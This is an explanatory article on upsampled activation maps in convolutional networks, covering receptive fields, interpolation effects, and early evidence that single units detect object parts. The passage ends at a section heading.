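# Upsampled activation maps in convolutional networks and the claim that single units detect object parts

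## What an upsampled activation map is

An upsampled activation map is a picture that shows where in an image one unit of a convolutional neural network responds. A convolutional network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to recognise what a new photograph contains. Its layers turn grids of numbers into new grids, and the last layers turn those into a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". The grids deep in the network are small, often 13 or 14 numbers across. To relate one of them to the photograph, researchers stretch it to the photograph's size, colour it and lay it on top. A warm-coloured patch then appears over, for example, a dog's head or a car's wheel.

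Researchers have concluded from such patches both that the pixels under the patch drove the response and that the unit had learned to detect heads or wheels. Much of the evidence comes from the period when convolutional networks dominated computer vision, roughly 2012 to 2020 according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). Transformers, a different architecture, have led the field since.

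### Convolution, units and maps

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer applies filters to these grids. A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large when the patch's bright pixels line up with positive weights and its dark pixels with negative ones. The network then slides the filter across the rest of the image, repeating the calculation at each position, in a process called convolution.

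In an example from Li and colleagues, the image is 32 by 32 pixels and the filter has 5 by 5 weights for each of the three colours. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, and each position yields a sum of 75 products. The resulting 28 by 28 grid of sums is called an activation map, or feature map, and each position in it is a map cell. The filter, applied at every position, is a unit, which many papers call a "filter" or "channel".

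A layer has many units and so produces many maps. Each filter in the next layer runs over all of those maps at once. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that each filter has a separate set of weights for every incoming map, and that the layer sums the results into one new map. A unit in the fifth layer therefore responds to combinations of fourth-layer responses, which in turn combine third-layer responses, and so on down to the pixels. Most networks replace negative values with zero between layers, so a deep map is often mostly zeros with a few positive cells.

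Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in the class scores it outputs. Nobody specifies which pattern a unit should detect, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

### Why the grids shrink

Part of the shrinkage happens at the borders, because a filter K cells wide fits into only W − K + 1 positions on an input W cells wide. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten successive layers of 5 by 5 filters cut an image from 240 pixels across to 200, removing 30% of its area. Designers usually prevent this by padding the input with a border of zeros.

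Most of the shrinkage is deliberate. A layer can move its filter several cells at a time, which Dumoulin and Visin point out is equivalent to moving it one cell at a time and discarding most of the results. A network can also use pooling, which replaces each small window of a map with one number, usually the largest. If a window holds 1, 1, 5 and 6, pooling keeps the 6 but discards its position in the window. Smaller grids save computation and let a cell in a later layer depend on a larger area of the image without very many layers. If a filter K cells wide moves S cells at a time across a map W cells wide, with P cells of padding on each side, the output is (W − K + 2P)/S + 1 cells wide, rounded down.

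The effect appears in AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the field's turn to convolutional networks. *CNN Architectures* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2018) lists the grid sizes below for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. The last column is calculated from the steps.

| Layer | Window | Step | Units | Grid | Stride in image pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11 | 4 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 4 |
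| Pooling 1 | 3 × 3 | 2 | – | 27 × 27 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 1 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 × 3 | 2 | – | 13 × 13 | 16 |
| Convolutions 3 and 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 384 each | 13 × 13 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 16 |

The stride of a layer is the distance in image pixels between the centres of two neighbouring map cells. It is the product of the steps of all operations up to that layer, so at convolution 5 it is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. (Textbooks also use "stride" for the step of a single operation, which at convolution 5 is 1.) The map of a convolution 5 unit has 169 numbers for an image of 51,529 pixels. The last convolutional layers of VGG16, a deeper network from 2014, have similarly small maps, with 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

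### Making the overlay

Suppose that a unit's map has only 3 by 3 cells, that the image has 12 by 12 pixels, and that the unit responds in two cells:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map has to grow fourfold in each direction, so each cell sits at the centre of a block of 4 by 4 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between the centres. It gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells, with more weight for closer cells. If a pixel lies a fraction *a* of the way from the left pair of cells to the right pair, and a fraction *b* of the way from the upper pair to the lower, its value is

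(1 − a)(1 − b) × upper left + a(1 − b) × upper right + (1 − a)b × lower left + ab × lower right.

Doing this by hand is easiest one direction at a time. The centre of the middle cell falls between pixel columns 6 and 7, and the centre of the right-hand cell between columns 10 and 11. Column 7 is half a pixel past the first centre, an eighth of the way to the second, so its value is 7/8 × 8 + 1/8 × 4 = 7.5. The same method turns the middle row 0, 8, 4 into 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4, 4. The last two pixels lie beyond the final centre and repeat its value. Stretching the columns in the same way reduces these values, more so farther from the middle row. In pixel rows 6 and 7, the closest to it, the 7.5 becomes 7/8 × 7.5, or about 6.56, which is the highest value in the upsampled map.

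Next comes scaling. Dividing every pixel by 6.56 puts the map on a scale from 0 to 100% of its own maximum:

| Pixel rows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 40 | 67 | 93 | 100 | 87 | 73 | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 29 | 48 | 67 | 71 | 62 | 52 | 43 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 29 | 40 | 43 | 37 | 31 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
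| 3 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 11 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A colour scale then turns the percentages into colours, typically from blue for low values to red for high ones, and the software blends the result with the photograph. Some researchers also apply a threshold to show only the strongest region. *Upsampling Map*, a documentation page for the Python toolbox DNNBrain, does this for unit 122 of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer.

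The smoothness and brightness of the finished picture come from the procedure, not the network. The network computed nine numbers, seven of them zero, and the two active cells cover 32 of the 144 pixels. The overlay colours 80 pixels, in gradations that the network did not compute. Nearest-neighbour enlargement would show two flat squares instead, because it copies each cell's value to its whole block. It is the default in *Base Classes* from Captum, a library of explanation methods. The brightness comes from scaling each map to its own maximum, so responses of 0.08 and 0.04 would give exactly the same picture as 8 and 4. DNNBrain guards against this by first selecting images that activate the unit strongly.

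Placement also depends on a convention. torchsample's *About Align Corners* describes two ways to fit a grid to an image: match the outer edges of the corner cells to the image's edges, as in the example above, or match the centres of the corner cells to the centres of the corner pixels. The second would move the example's right-hand cell outward by a pixel and a half. Neither is quite right for AlexNet, whose 13 cells sit 16 pixels apart and do not reach the borders. Stretching its grid edge to edge puts the outermost cells about 9 pixels too far out. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, avoid this error by anchoring each cell at the centre of the image region it depends on. Plain resizing is simpler and good enough for a rough look at a picture, but the error can matter in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a small object part.

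### Two uses and a shared assumption

In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) distinguish interpretation from explanation, two aims that the same picture can serve. Interpretation means finding out what a trained network has learned. For a single unit, this means finding out what it responds to in general, usually by collecting its top images, the images in a dataset that activate it most strongly, and looking for what the bright patches have in common. Explanation means finding out why the network made a particular decision about a particular image. It usually produces a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which image regions matter to the network's output. Most such explanations combine the maps of many units, since a class score rarely depends on only one.

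The aims call for different evidence. A unit may respond to wheels in thousands of images and still have no influence on the score for "bus" in a given image. Researchers test for influence by ablation, in which they set the unit's output to zero and measure any loss in the network's performance. A heatmap may be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used for this image, yet reveal little about what any one unit does on other images.

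Both uses assume that the value of a map cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. This assumption appears in a comment in Captum's code: users can view an enlarged map as a mask over the input because the layer's output "spatially matches the original input image". There is good reason to believe part of this, because convolution preserves layout. If a dog moves 16 pixels to the right, the responses to it in AlexNet's fifth layer move one cell to the right, at least away from the borders. But each cell has a theoretical receptive field, which is all the pixels that could affect it given the architecture, and in deep layers this field is far larger than the block the overlay colours for that cell. A high value therefore shows that something in the field activated the unit strongly, but not where in the field it was.

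### Parts, detectors and scores

A semantic part is a region of an object that people have a name for, such as a wheel, an ear or a beak. A part detector is a unit that responds to most instances of a part and to little else. The images that activate a unit most strongly mainly help test whether it responds to little else. But even if its twenty strongest responses all fall on wheels, the unit may miss most of the other wheels in the dataset, and its weaker responses may fall on plates, coins and faces.

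Two scores quantify such judgements. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area two regions share by the area they cover together, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In the worked example, keeping only the pixels at 50% or more leaves a region of 24 pixels. If a person had marked the 16 pixels beneath the middle cell as a wheel, the two regions would share 14 pixels and cover 26 together, for an IoU of 14/26, or 0.54. Almost half of the combined area is mismatch, even though the unit's strongest cell lies exactly on the wheel.

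Average precision (AP) scores a detector over a whole dataset. To compute it, we rank all detections from strongest to weakest. At each correct detection, we calculate the share of detections so far that were correct. AP is the average of these shares over all true instances, with zero for any instance the detector misses. For example, if the dataset contains two wheels and the ranked detections are right, wrong and right, the AP is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. If the detector never finds the second wheel, the AP drops to 0.5. Both missed parts and false alarms therefore lower the score.

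With these tools, researchers can ask separately whether any bright spot on an overlay marks the pixels that caused the response, and whether the unit that produced it detects an object part.

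## Why maps from deep layers are coarse and broad

The glow in an overlay is broad because neighbouring cells in a deep map correspond to widely spaced points in the photograph. The region of the photograph that affects each cell is also broad, because every layer combines values from neighbouring cells in the layer below. The two widths rarely match, and the glow around an isolated bright cell is often narrower than the region that affects the cell.

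### The theoretical field, layer by layer

In AlexNet's first layer, a cell depends on the 11 by 11 pixels beneath its filter. A cell in the pooling layer that follows depends on three neighbouring first-layer cells in each direction. Those cells sit 4 pixels apart, so the outer two extend the field by 4 pixels on each side, from 11 pixels to 19. The same reasoning works at every layer. A window *k* cells wide adds *k* − 1 cells to the width, and each added cell counts for as many pixels as the stride reached so far. If *r* is the width of the field and *j* the stride, both starting at 1, and *s* is the layer's step, then

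new *r* = old *r* + (*k* − 1) × old *j*

new *j* = old *j* × *s*

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, applies this recursion to a network called Impala, whose first four operations give widths of 3, 5, 9 and 13 pixels. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) solve the recursion to get a single sum. Starting from a width of 1, each layer adds *k* − 1 times the product of all earlier steps. Padding does not appear in the sum because it moves the fields without changing their size.

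For AlexNet the recursion runs as follows.

| Layer | Window *k* | Stride before the layer | Pixels added | Field width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
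| Pooling 5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

The receptive field grows mostly in the later layers. A 3 by 3 filter at convolution 5 adds three times as many pixels to its width as the 11 by 11 filter at convolution 1, because the cells in convolution 5's input are 16 image pixels apart.

A central cell at convolution 5 depends on a square of 163 by 163 pixels, called its receptive field. This square covers about half the photograph and has about 100 times the area of the cell's own 16 by 16 block. The receptive fields of horizontally adjacent cells are offset by only 16 pixels, so they share 147 of their 163 columns. The pixel in the exact middle of the photograph lies in the receptive fields of 121 of the map's 169 cells, so changing it could change all 121 values.

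In later networks, receptive fields become wider than the input photograph, which is usually 224 pixels across. Araujo and colleagues calculate that receptive fields at the last layer are 212 pixels wide in VGG16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,507 in ResNet-152. ResNets are a family of deep networks from 2015, and the number in each name is the number of layers. Based on the architecture alone, nearly any pixel could have contributed to nearly any bright cell in a ResNet's map.

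### How wide the glow is

The width of a bright region in the upsampled map depends only on the stride and on how many neighbouring cells are active. With bilinear interpolation, the value of an isolated active cell falls linearly to zero at the centre of the next cell on each side, so its profile is a triangle two strides wide. Three equal active cells in a row give a trapezoid four strides wide.

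| Active cells | AlexNet, convolution 5 (stride 16) | ResNet, last layer (stride 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32 pixels wide, 2% of the photograph | 64 pixels wide, 8% |
| Block of 3 by 3 | 64 pixels wide, 8% | 128 pixels wide, 33% |

A ResNet's last map has only 7 by 7 cells, and upsampling spreads each cell's activation into the area around it, so nine active cells are enough to colour a third of the photograph. The overlay also cannot show anything smaller than the area over which one cell spreads. If a cat's eye 10 pixels wide activates a single cell, the coloured area is 32 pixels wide in AlexNet and 64 in a ResNet.

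Interpolation can exaggerate or understate the size of whatever caused a unit to respond. With the cat's eye, the highlighted region is larger than the cause. But suppose that a unit responds to a dog's whole head, 90 pixels across, and that only one cell at convolution 5 is active. The highlighted region is still 32 pixels wide and covers perhaps only the muzzle. A reader would conclude that the unit responds to muzzles, although the ears and forehead contributed too. Which error is more likely depends on how much of the theoretical receptive field affects the unit's response in practice.

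### Why central pixels matter most

The theoretical field includes every pixel that can affect the cell's value, no matter how little. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out how influence is distributed within it. They measured a pixel's influence with a partial derivative, which is the change in the cell's value per unit of change in the pixel, for a very small change. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is more than negligible.

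Central pixels have more influence because more routes connect them to the output cell. Suppose the input is a single row of pixels and each layer's filter is three cells wide, with every weight equal to one. After one layer, each of the three pixels in the receptive field has one route to the output cell. After two layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. After four layers, the nine pixels have 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1. A route from an edge pixel has to move inward at every layer, while a route from the central pixel can go straight up or move to one side and return. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 19 × 19 = 361 routes and a corner pixel has one.

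These numbers already resemble a Gaussian, or bell curve, and they come closer to one as layers accumulate. The reason is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random steps has a roughly Gaussian distribution. A route chosen at random is such a sum: at each layer it moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. Variances of independent steps add up, so *n* layers give *n* times the variance of one layer. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and therefore grows with √*n*. For filters *k* cells wide with equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive

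standard deviation = √(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12).

The theoretical field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 cells wide, so it grows with *n* itself. The effective field gets wider with depth but fills a shrinking share of the theoretical one. The formula gives these values for filters three cells wide that move one cell at a time:

| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Width holding about 95% of the influence | Share of theoretical width |
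|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 10 | 49% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 21 | 26% |
| 160 | 321 | 10.3 | 41 | 13% |

Each fourfold increase in depth doubles the effective width and halves the share.

The proof assumes that all layers have the same weights and that none of these is negative, conditions that real networks only partly meet. For random weights of either sign, Luo and colleagues apply the argument to the variance of the derivative. For networks that replace negative values with zero, they must also assume that the resulting gradients are independent of the weights. Their simulations still came close to the predictions. The effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and the share fell as depth to the power −0.43 (predicted −0.5).

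Taking larger steps between positions widens the effective field, because a sideways move in a later layer then covers more pixels. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, narrow it by adding routes with no sideways move. Training can also widen the effective field. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel, its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide.

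### Measuring the field with occluders

A more direct method is to cover parts of a photograph and see whether the unit's response changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. From about 200,000 images they took the ones that activated a given unit most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each and covered a different spot in every copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. For each image, they mapped the pixels that changed the unit's activation a lot when covered. They then centred each map on the unit's strongest cell and averaged the maps.

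The table compares their results with the theoretical widths. The third column is a rough prediction based on the reasoning of Luo and colleagues, and it assumes that all weights within a window are equal. Under that assumption, a layer with a *k* × *k* window adds (*k*² − 1)/12 times the square of the cumulative stride of the layers before it to the variance. The column gives the width that spans one standard deviation on either side of the centre.

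| Layer | Theoretical width | Predicted width | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 9 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 28 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 38 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 46 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 59 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pooling 5 the measured region is about 72 pixels wide, which is 14% of the theoretical area. From pooling 2 onwards, the measured widths are between 1.2 and 1.4 times the predicted ones. The exact ratio means little, since it depends on where one draws the edge of a region that fades out gradually. But the steady ratio suggests that the counting of routes captures most of what happens in a trained AlexNet. (Pooling 1 is an exception, perhaps because a patch 11 pixels wide is too blunt to measure such a small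 field.)

These measurements also help compare the width of a bright spot on the map with the width of the image region that caused it. Convolution 5 lies between convolution 4 and pooling 5, so its typical receptive field is probably 60 to 72 pixels wide. Upsampling turns an isolated active cell in that layer into a spot 32 pixels wide, only about half the width of the field. At pooling 5 the stride is 32 pixels, so the spot is 64 pixels wide, which is close to the width of the typical field there.

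The 72-pixel figure is an average, so it does not identify which pixels caused a particular bright spot. If the decisive pixels lie left of the cell in one photograph and right of it in another, averaging produces a wide, centred region that fits neither. The units also differ a good deal, with a spread of about 20 pixels. Zhou and colleagues used these measured fields to cut out image regions for people to label, and concluded from the labels that many units detect objects.

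### Deeper and newer networks

The mismatch is larger for ResNets. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) computed how much each pixel influences the central cell of the last 7 by 7 grid, with the cell's value averaged over all units. They discarded negative influences and repeated this over a set of bird photographs. A Gaussian fitted the result fairly well, with a standard deviation of about 60 pixels for each of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The theoretical receptive fields of the versions they used are 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels wide, respectively.

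The effective receptive field stayed the same size while depth tripled, which contradicts the square-root rule, as Kim and colleagues point out. Skip connections probably explain this. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a ResNet behaves like a collection of much shallower networks. If so, extra layers would widen the field very little.

A standard deviation of 60 pixels is still large compared with the overlay. If the influence follows a Gaussian of that width, cut off at the edges of a 224-pixel photograph, the pixels under the central cell's 64-pixel tent supply less than a fifth of the influence, and the cell's own block of 32 by 32 pixels supplies about 5%. The influence also varies less smoothly than the glow. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in which adjacent pixels differ sharply. It arises when a window with an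 odd width moves two cells at a time, because some pixels then fall into more windows than their neighbours.

Newer convolutional networks often have wider filters, which enlarge the effective field much faster than extra layers do. Ding and colleagues measured the effective field by finding the smallest central region that held a given share of the influence on the central cell. They used 50 photographs enlarged to 1,024 pixels across, so that the edges would cut off less of the field. *FFNet* (2024) reports the same measure for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 7 by 7 filters. Ding and colleagues' RepLKNet-31 has filters up to 31 cells wide.

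| Network | Area holding 50% of the influence | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

In ResNet-101, the region that holds half the influence covers 3.2% of the area, equivalent to a square about 183 pixels wide. In RepLKNet-31, that region is more than 670 pixels wide, so the network's deep maps show very little about where in the photograph the cause of an activation lies.

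Networks with very wide filters can lose the bell shape. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, compared ResNet-101 with two wide-filter networks, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T. ResNet-101 had a small, bell-shaped field. In the wide-filter networks, either pixels in odd places away from the centre had a strong influence, or near and far pixels mattered about equally. Wang and Xi's own network combines filters 7, 9 and 11 cells wide to get a broad field that still peaks in the middle. In one comparison it classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 81.8% for a version with filters 27 to 31 cells wide. Reading an overlay depends on a centre-weighted field, which only some current designs have.

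In the most recent measurement, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, tracked the effective receptive field through the four stages of ResNet-50, using 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. From each stage to the next, the stride doubles, while the standard deviation of the field grew by a factor of 2.29 on average. Over the three transitions, the field therefore widens about twelvefold, but the spot that upsampling produces from an isolated cell widens only eightfold. The deeper the layer, the more this spot understates the region of the image that influences the cell.

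### Fine position inside coarse fields

Deep layers can keep track of position despite their wide fields. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) tested this in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* with a network almost identical to AlexNet. They divided a photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and described each patch by the responses of all units in the cell above it. They then replaced each patch with the one that had the most similar responses in a database of at least a million patches, or with an average of the five most similar.

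The replacements put a bicycle's tyres and a cat's eyes and nose in the right places, even at convolution 5, where the field is 163 pixels wide. They became less exact with depth, so a cat might receive eyes of another colour or shape. If the responses depended equally on everything in the field, a replacement could have come from any part of it, and the picture would have been noise. Long and colleagues made such a picture for comparison by choosing patches at random from neighbourhoods as large as a convolution 3 field, and the real replacements were far better than the random ones.

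Three further tests used keypoints, which are points that people had marked in photographs, such as a cat's left eye. The baseline was SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image structure.

- **Alignment.** Long and colleagues warped photographs of similar objects onto one another and checked whether the keypoints landed within 10% of the object's size of the right place. Convolution 4 responses got 24.9% right and SIFT 24.7%, against 19.9% for copying positions without warping. With a tolerance of 2.5%, the scores were 4.1%, 3.6% and 2.4%.
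- **Naming.** Given a keypoint's location, a simple classifier had to name it. It was right 56% of the time with convolution 4 responses and 51% with the best version of SIFT.
- **Pinpointing.** They evaluated classifiers for a cat's left eye and nose at every pixel around the true location. The strongest responses often clustered more tightly than the 16-pixel stride.

These results fit the theory of Luo and colleagues. If central pixels dominate, a cell's responses depend mostly on what lies near the centre of its field. But the results do not justify overlaying a single unit's map on the image, because every test used hundreds of units together, and the keypoint classifiers had learned from labelled examples how to weight them. A group of units can fix a position precisely even if each responds over a wide area, much as several rough distance estimates can together fix a location on a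 map.

The pinpointing test also shows that interpolation cannot recover a unit's responses between the points a deep map records. These points are 16 pixels apart, and interpolation only fills in values linearly between them. Measuring the actual responses there requires shifting the photograph by a few pixels and running the network again.

### Why the result looks like a saliency map

Overlays from deep layers often show one soft, bright patch over the main subject, which is also what people expect of a saliency map. Six factors contribute to this appearance, and only two of them come from how the map is displayed.

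| Cause | Where it lies | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Few cells | Network | No patch can be narrower than two strides |
| Overlapping fields | Network | One object affects many neighbouring cells |
| Tolerance to shifts | Network | Several of those cells respond strongly, and their glows merge |
| Interpolation | Display | Hard-edged squares become smooth gradients |
| Scaling each map to its own maximum | Display | Every map with any response has a bright peak |
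| Subjects in the centre | Photographs | A patch in the middle falls on the subject, whatever the unit detects |

Overlapping fields let neighbouring cells respond to the same object, but whether they do depends on the unit's tolerance to shifts. If the unit responds only when a wheel is within 8 pixels of the centre of its field, one cell is active. If it still responds when the wheel is 24 pixels off centre, the cells on either side are active too, and the patch at convolution 5 is 64 pixels wide or more. Since every cell in a map applies the same filters, the width of the patch around a small object mostly reflects the unit's tolerance and is weak evidence of the object's size.

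Pooling creates some of this tolerance directly. AlexNet's pooling windows are three cells wide and move two cells at a time, so neighbouring windows share a cell. If a row of responses reads 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, the first window holds 0, 0, 9 and the second holds 9, 0, 0, so both output 9. One active cell has become two, and in two dimensions it can become four. At pooling 5, where the stride is 32, a single active cell from convolution 5 can therefore produce a patch 96 pixels wide, over 40% of the photograph's width.

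The photographs are the easiest cause to overlook. Most of these networks trained on ImageNet, which Zhou and colleagues describe as object-centric. Suppose a dog fills a central square about 134 pixels wide, or 60% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. In a ResNet, activity in the central 3 by 3 cells produces a patch 128 pixels wide, which fits inside that square. The overlay seems to pick out the dog even if the unit responded to grass between its legs or to the texture of its collar.

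Researchers can remove the display's effect on a map without changing the network. They can draw the cells as plain squares and use one colour scale for all images, so that a wheel unit's faint response to a cat looks faint. They can also use photographs with the subject near an edge, or with several objects, to check whether the patch follows the subject. Any breadth that remains comes from the network. To trace it to particular pixels, researchers have to alter the photograph, as Zhou and colleagues did with their occluders, and measure how the response changes.

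## Early readings of units as object and part detectors

Between 2013 and 2015, several groups studied AlexNet and similar networks and reported units that respond to dog faces, birds' legs, lamps and text. Their evidence was mostly visual and came from the images that activated each unit most strongly. The groups used different methods to pick out the region that seemed to matter in each image, and most did not simply upsample the unit's activation map.

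### Projecting a response back to pixels

Anyone can view first-layer filters as small colour pictures, but the weights of deeper filters mean little by themselves. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got around this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained network's operations in reverse. They start with an ordinary forward pass, keep the value of one cell in one unit's map, and set everything else in that layer to zero. Three steps then take the value down through each layer until it reaches the pixels:

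1. Unpool. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so the forward pass records where that value was. If a window held 1, 1, 5 and 6, the record, called a switch, points to the fourth position. On the way back, the value goes to that position and the other three get zero.
2. Rectify. Negative values become zero, as they do in the forward pass.
3. Filter. Each value spreads over the cells that the filter read, in proportion to the filter's weights. With weights of 2, −1 and 3, a value of 4 becomes 8, −4 and 12, and the next rectification removes the −4.

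The result looks like a small piece of the photograph in which some structures stand out and others fade. It has edges and shapes, unlike an upsampled map.

Zeiler and Fergus trained a variant of AlexNet on ImageNet and made these pictures for a random selection of units. For each unit they showed the nine strongest activations in the validation photographs, next to the matching patches of the photographs. Layer 2 units responded to corners and edges, and layer 3 units to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 units were more class-specific, responding to things such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to "entire objects with significant pose variation", such as keyboards and dogs. These descriptions are based on each unit's strongest activations, and Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many dog faces the dog-face unit missed.

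One layer 5 unit shows why cropped photographs were not enough. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections emphasised the grass behind the objects. A reader who saw only the patches would have looked for something the foreground objects shared.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projection method by sliding a grey square over three photographs and recording the total activation of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to each. Activation fell sharply when the square covered the region visible in the unit's projection. This is direct evidence about which pixels caused the response, though only for three units on one photograph each.

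The same test showed that a unit's response and the network's decision can depend on different parts of an image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the score for the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest unit responded to people's faces, while the class score depended on the dog.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether a layer as a whole responds consistently to parts. They masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five frontal photographs of dogs and recorded which of the layer's values rose and which fell. They then measured how often the directions of change disagreed between dogs. At layer 5 the disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses, against 0.107 for random patches. At layer 7 the difference was much smaller (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073). Covering an eye therefore affects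 layer 5 in a fairly consistent way, but this could happen without any single unit detecting eyes.

### How much of the picture comes from the unit

The sharpness of the projections is a weak guide to what a unit detects. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches from that forward pass, and projected back from a different unit chosen at random, or from a random mixture of units. The picture barely changed, particularly for the deepest layers. Most of its structure came from the switches, which record the photograph's layout. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not have Zeiler and Fergus's custom network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than Zeiler and Fergus's.

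In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically that a deconvnet approximately recovers the input image even from an untrained network with random weights, provided the network has pooling and enough filters. They also found that in a trained VGG16, the deconvnet picture of a tabby cat stayed nearly the same whichever class score they projected back.

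Zeiler and Fergus rectified the backward signal instead of using an exact derivative, which would block the signal wherever the forward pass had produced a zero. They did this because, as they report in the version of their paper published in 2014, the exact derivative gave much less clear pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that rectifying the backward signal is what brings out the image's edges.

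These criticisms do not affect all of the original evidence. If a unit's nine strongest responses all come from dog faces, that is evidence about what the unit responds to, even without a projection. The grey-square test does not depend on the projection either. The interpretation of the grass unit is more doubtful, because it rests on the projections and the photographs alone did not suggest it.

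### Top regions and a plain map

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used a simpler visualization. They treated a unit as if it were an object detector and ran it on about 10 million candidate regions, which are rectangles that a separate program proposes as likely to contain an object. They then displayed the 16 regions with the highest activation and outlined the unit's receptive field in white. The units came from the pool5 layer, where the theoretical receptive field covers most of the input, so the outline does little to show which part of the image caused the activation.

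Of the six units in Girshick and colleagues' main figure, one responded to people and another to text. Others responded to red blobs or shiny reflections, and one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. In a photograph collection with many dogs and few dot patterns, that last unit would have looked like a dog-face detector. They concluded that the network combines a small number of units tuned to classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. In a distributed representation, many units jointly encode each property.

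*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) shows a plain activation map, the 13 by 13 grid of unit 151 in the fifth convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet. According to the caption, which is reproduced in a 2017 lecture from the Swedish university KTH, the unit responds to human and animal faces across changes in scale, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no face class, but many of its photographs contain faces, and the network apparently learned about them because they help to recognise other things.

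### Asking people to name units

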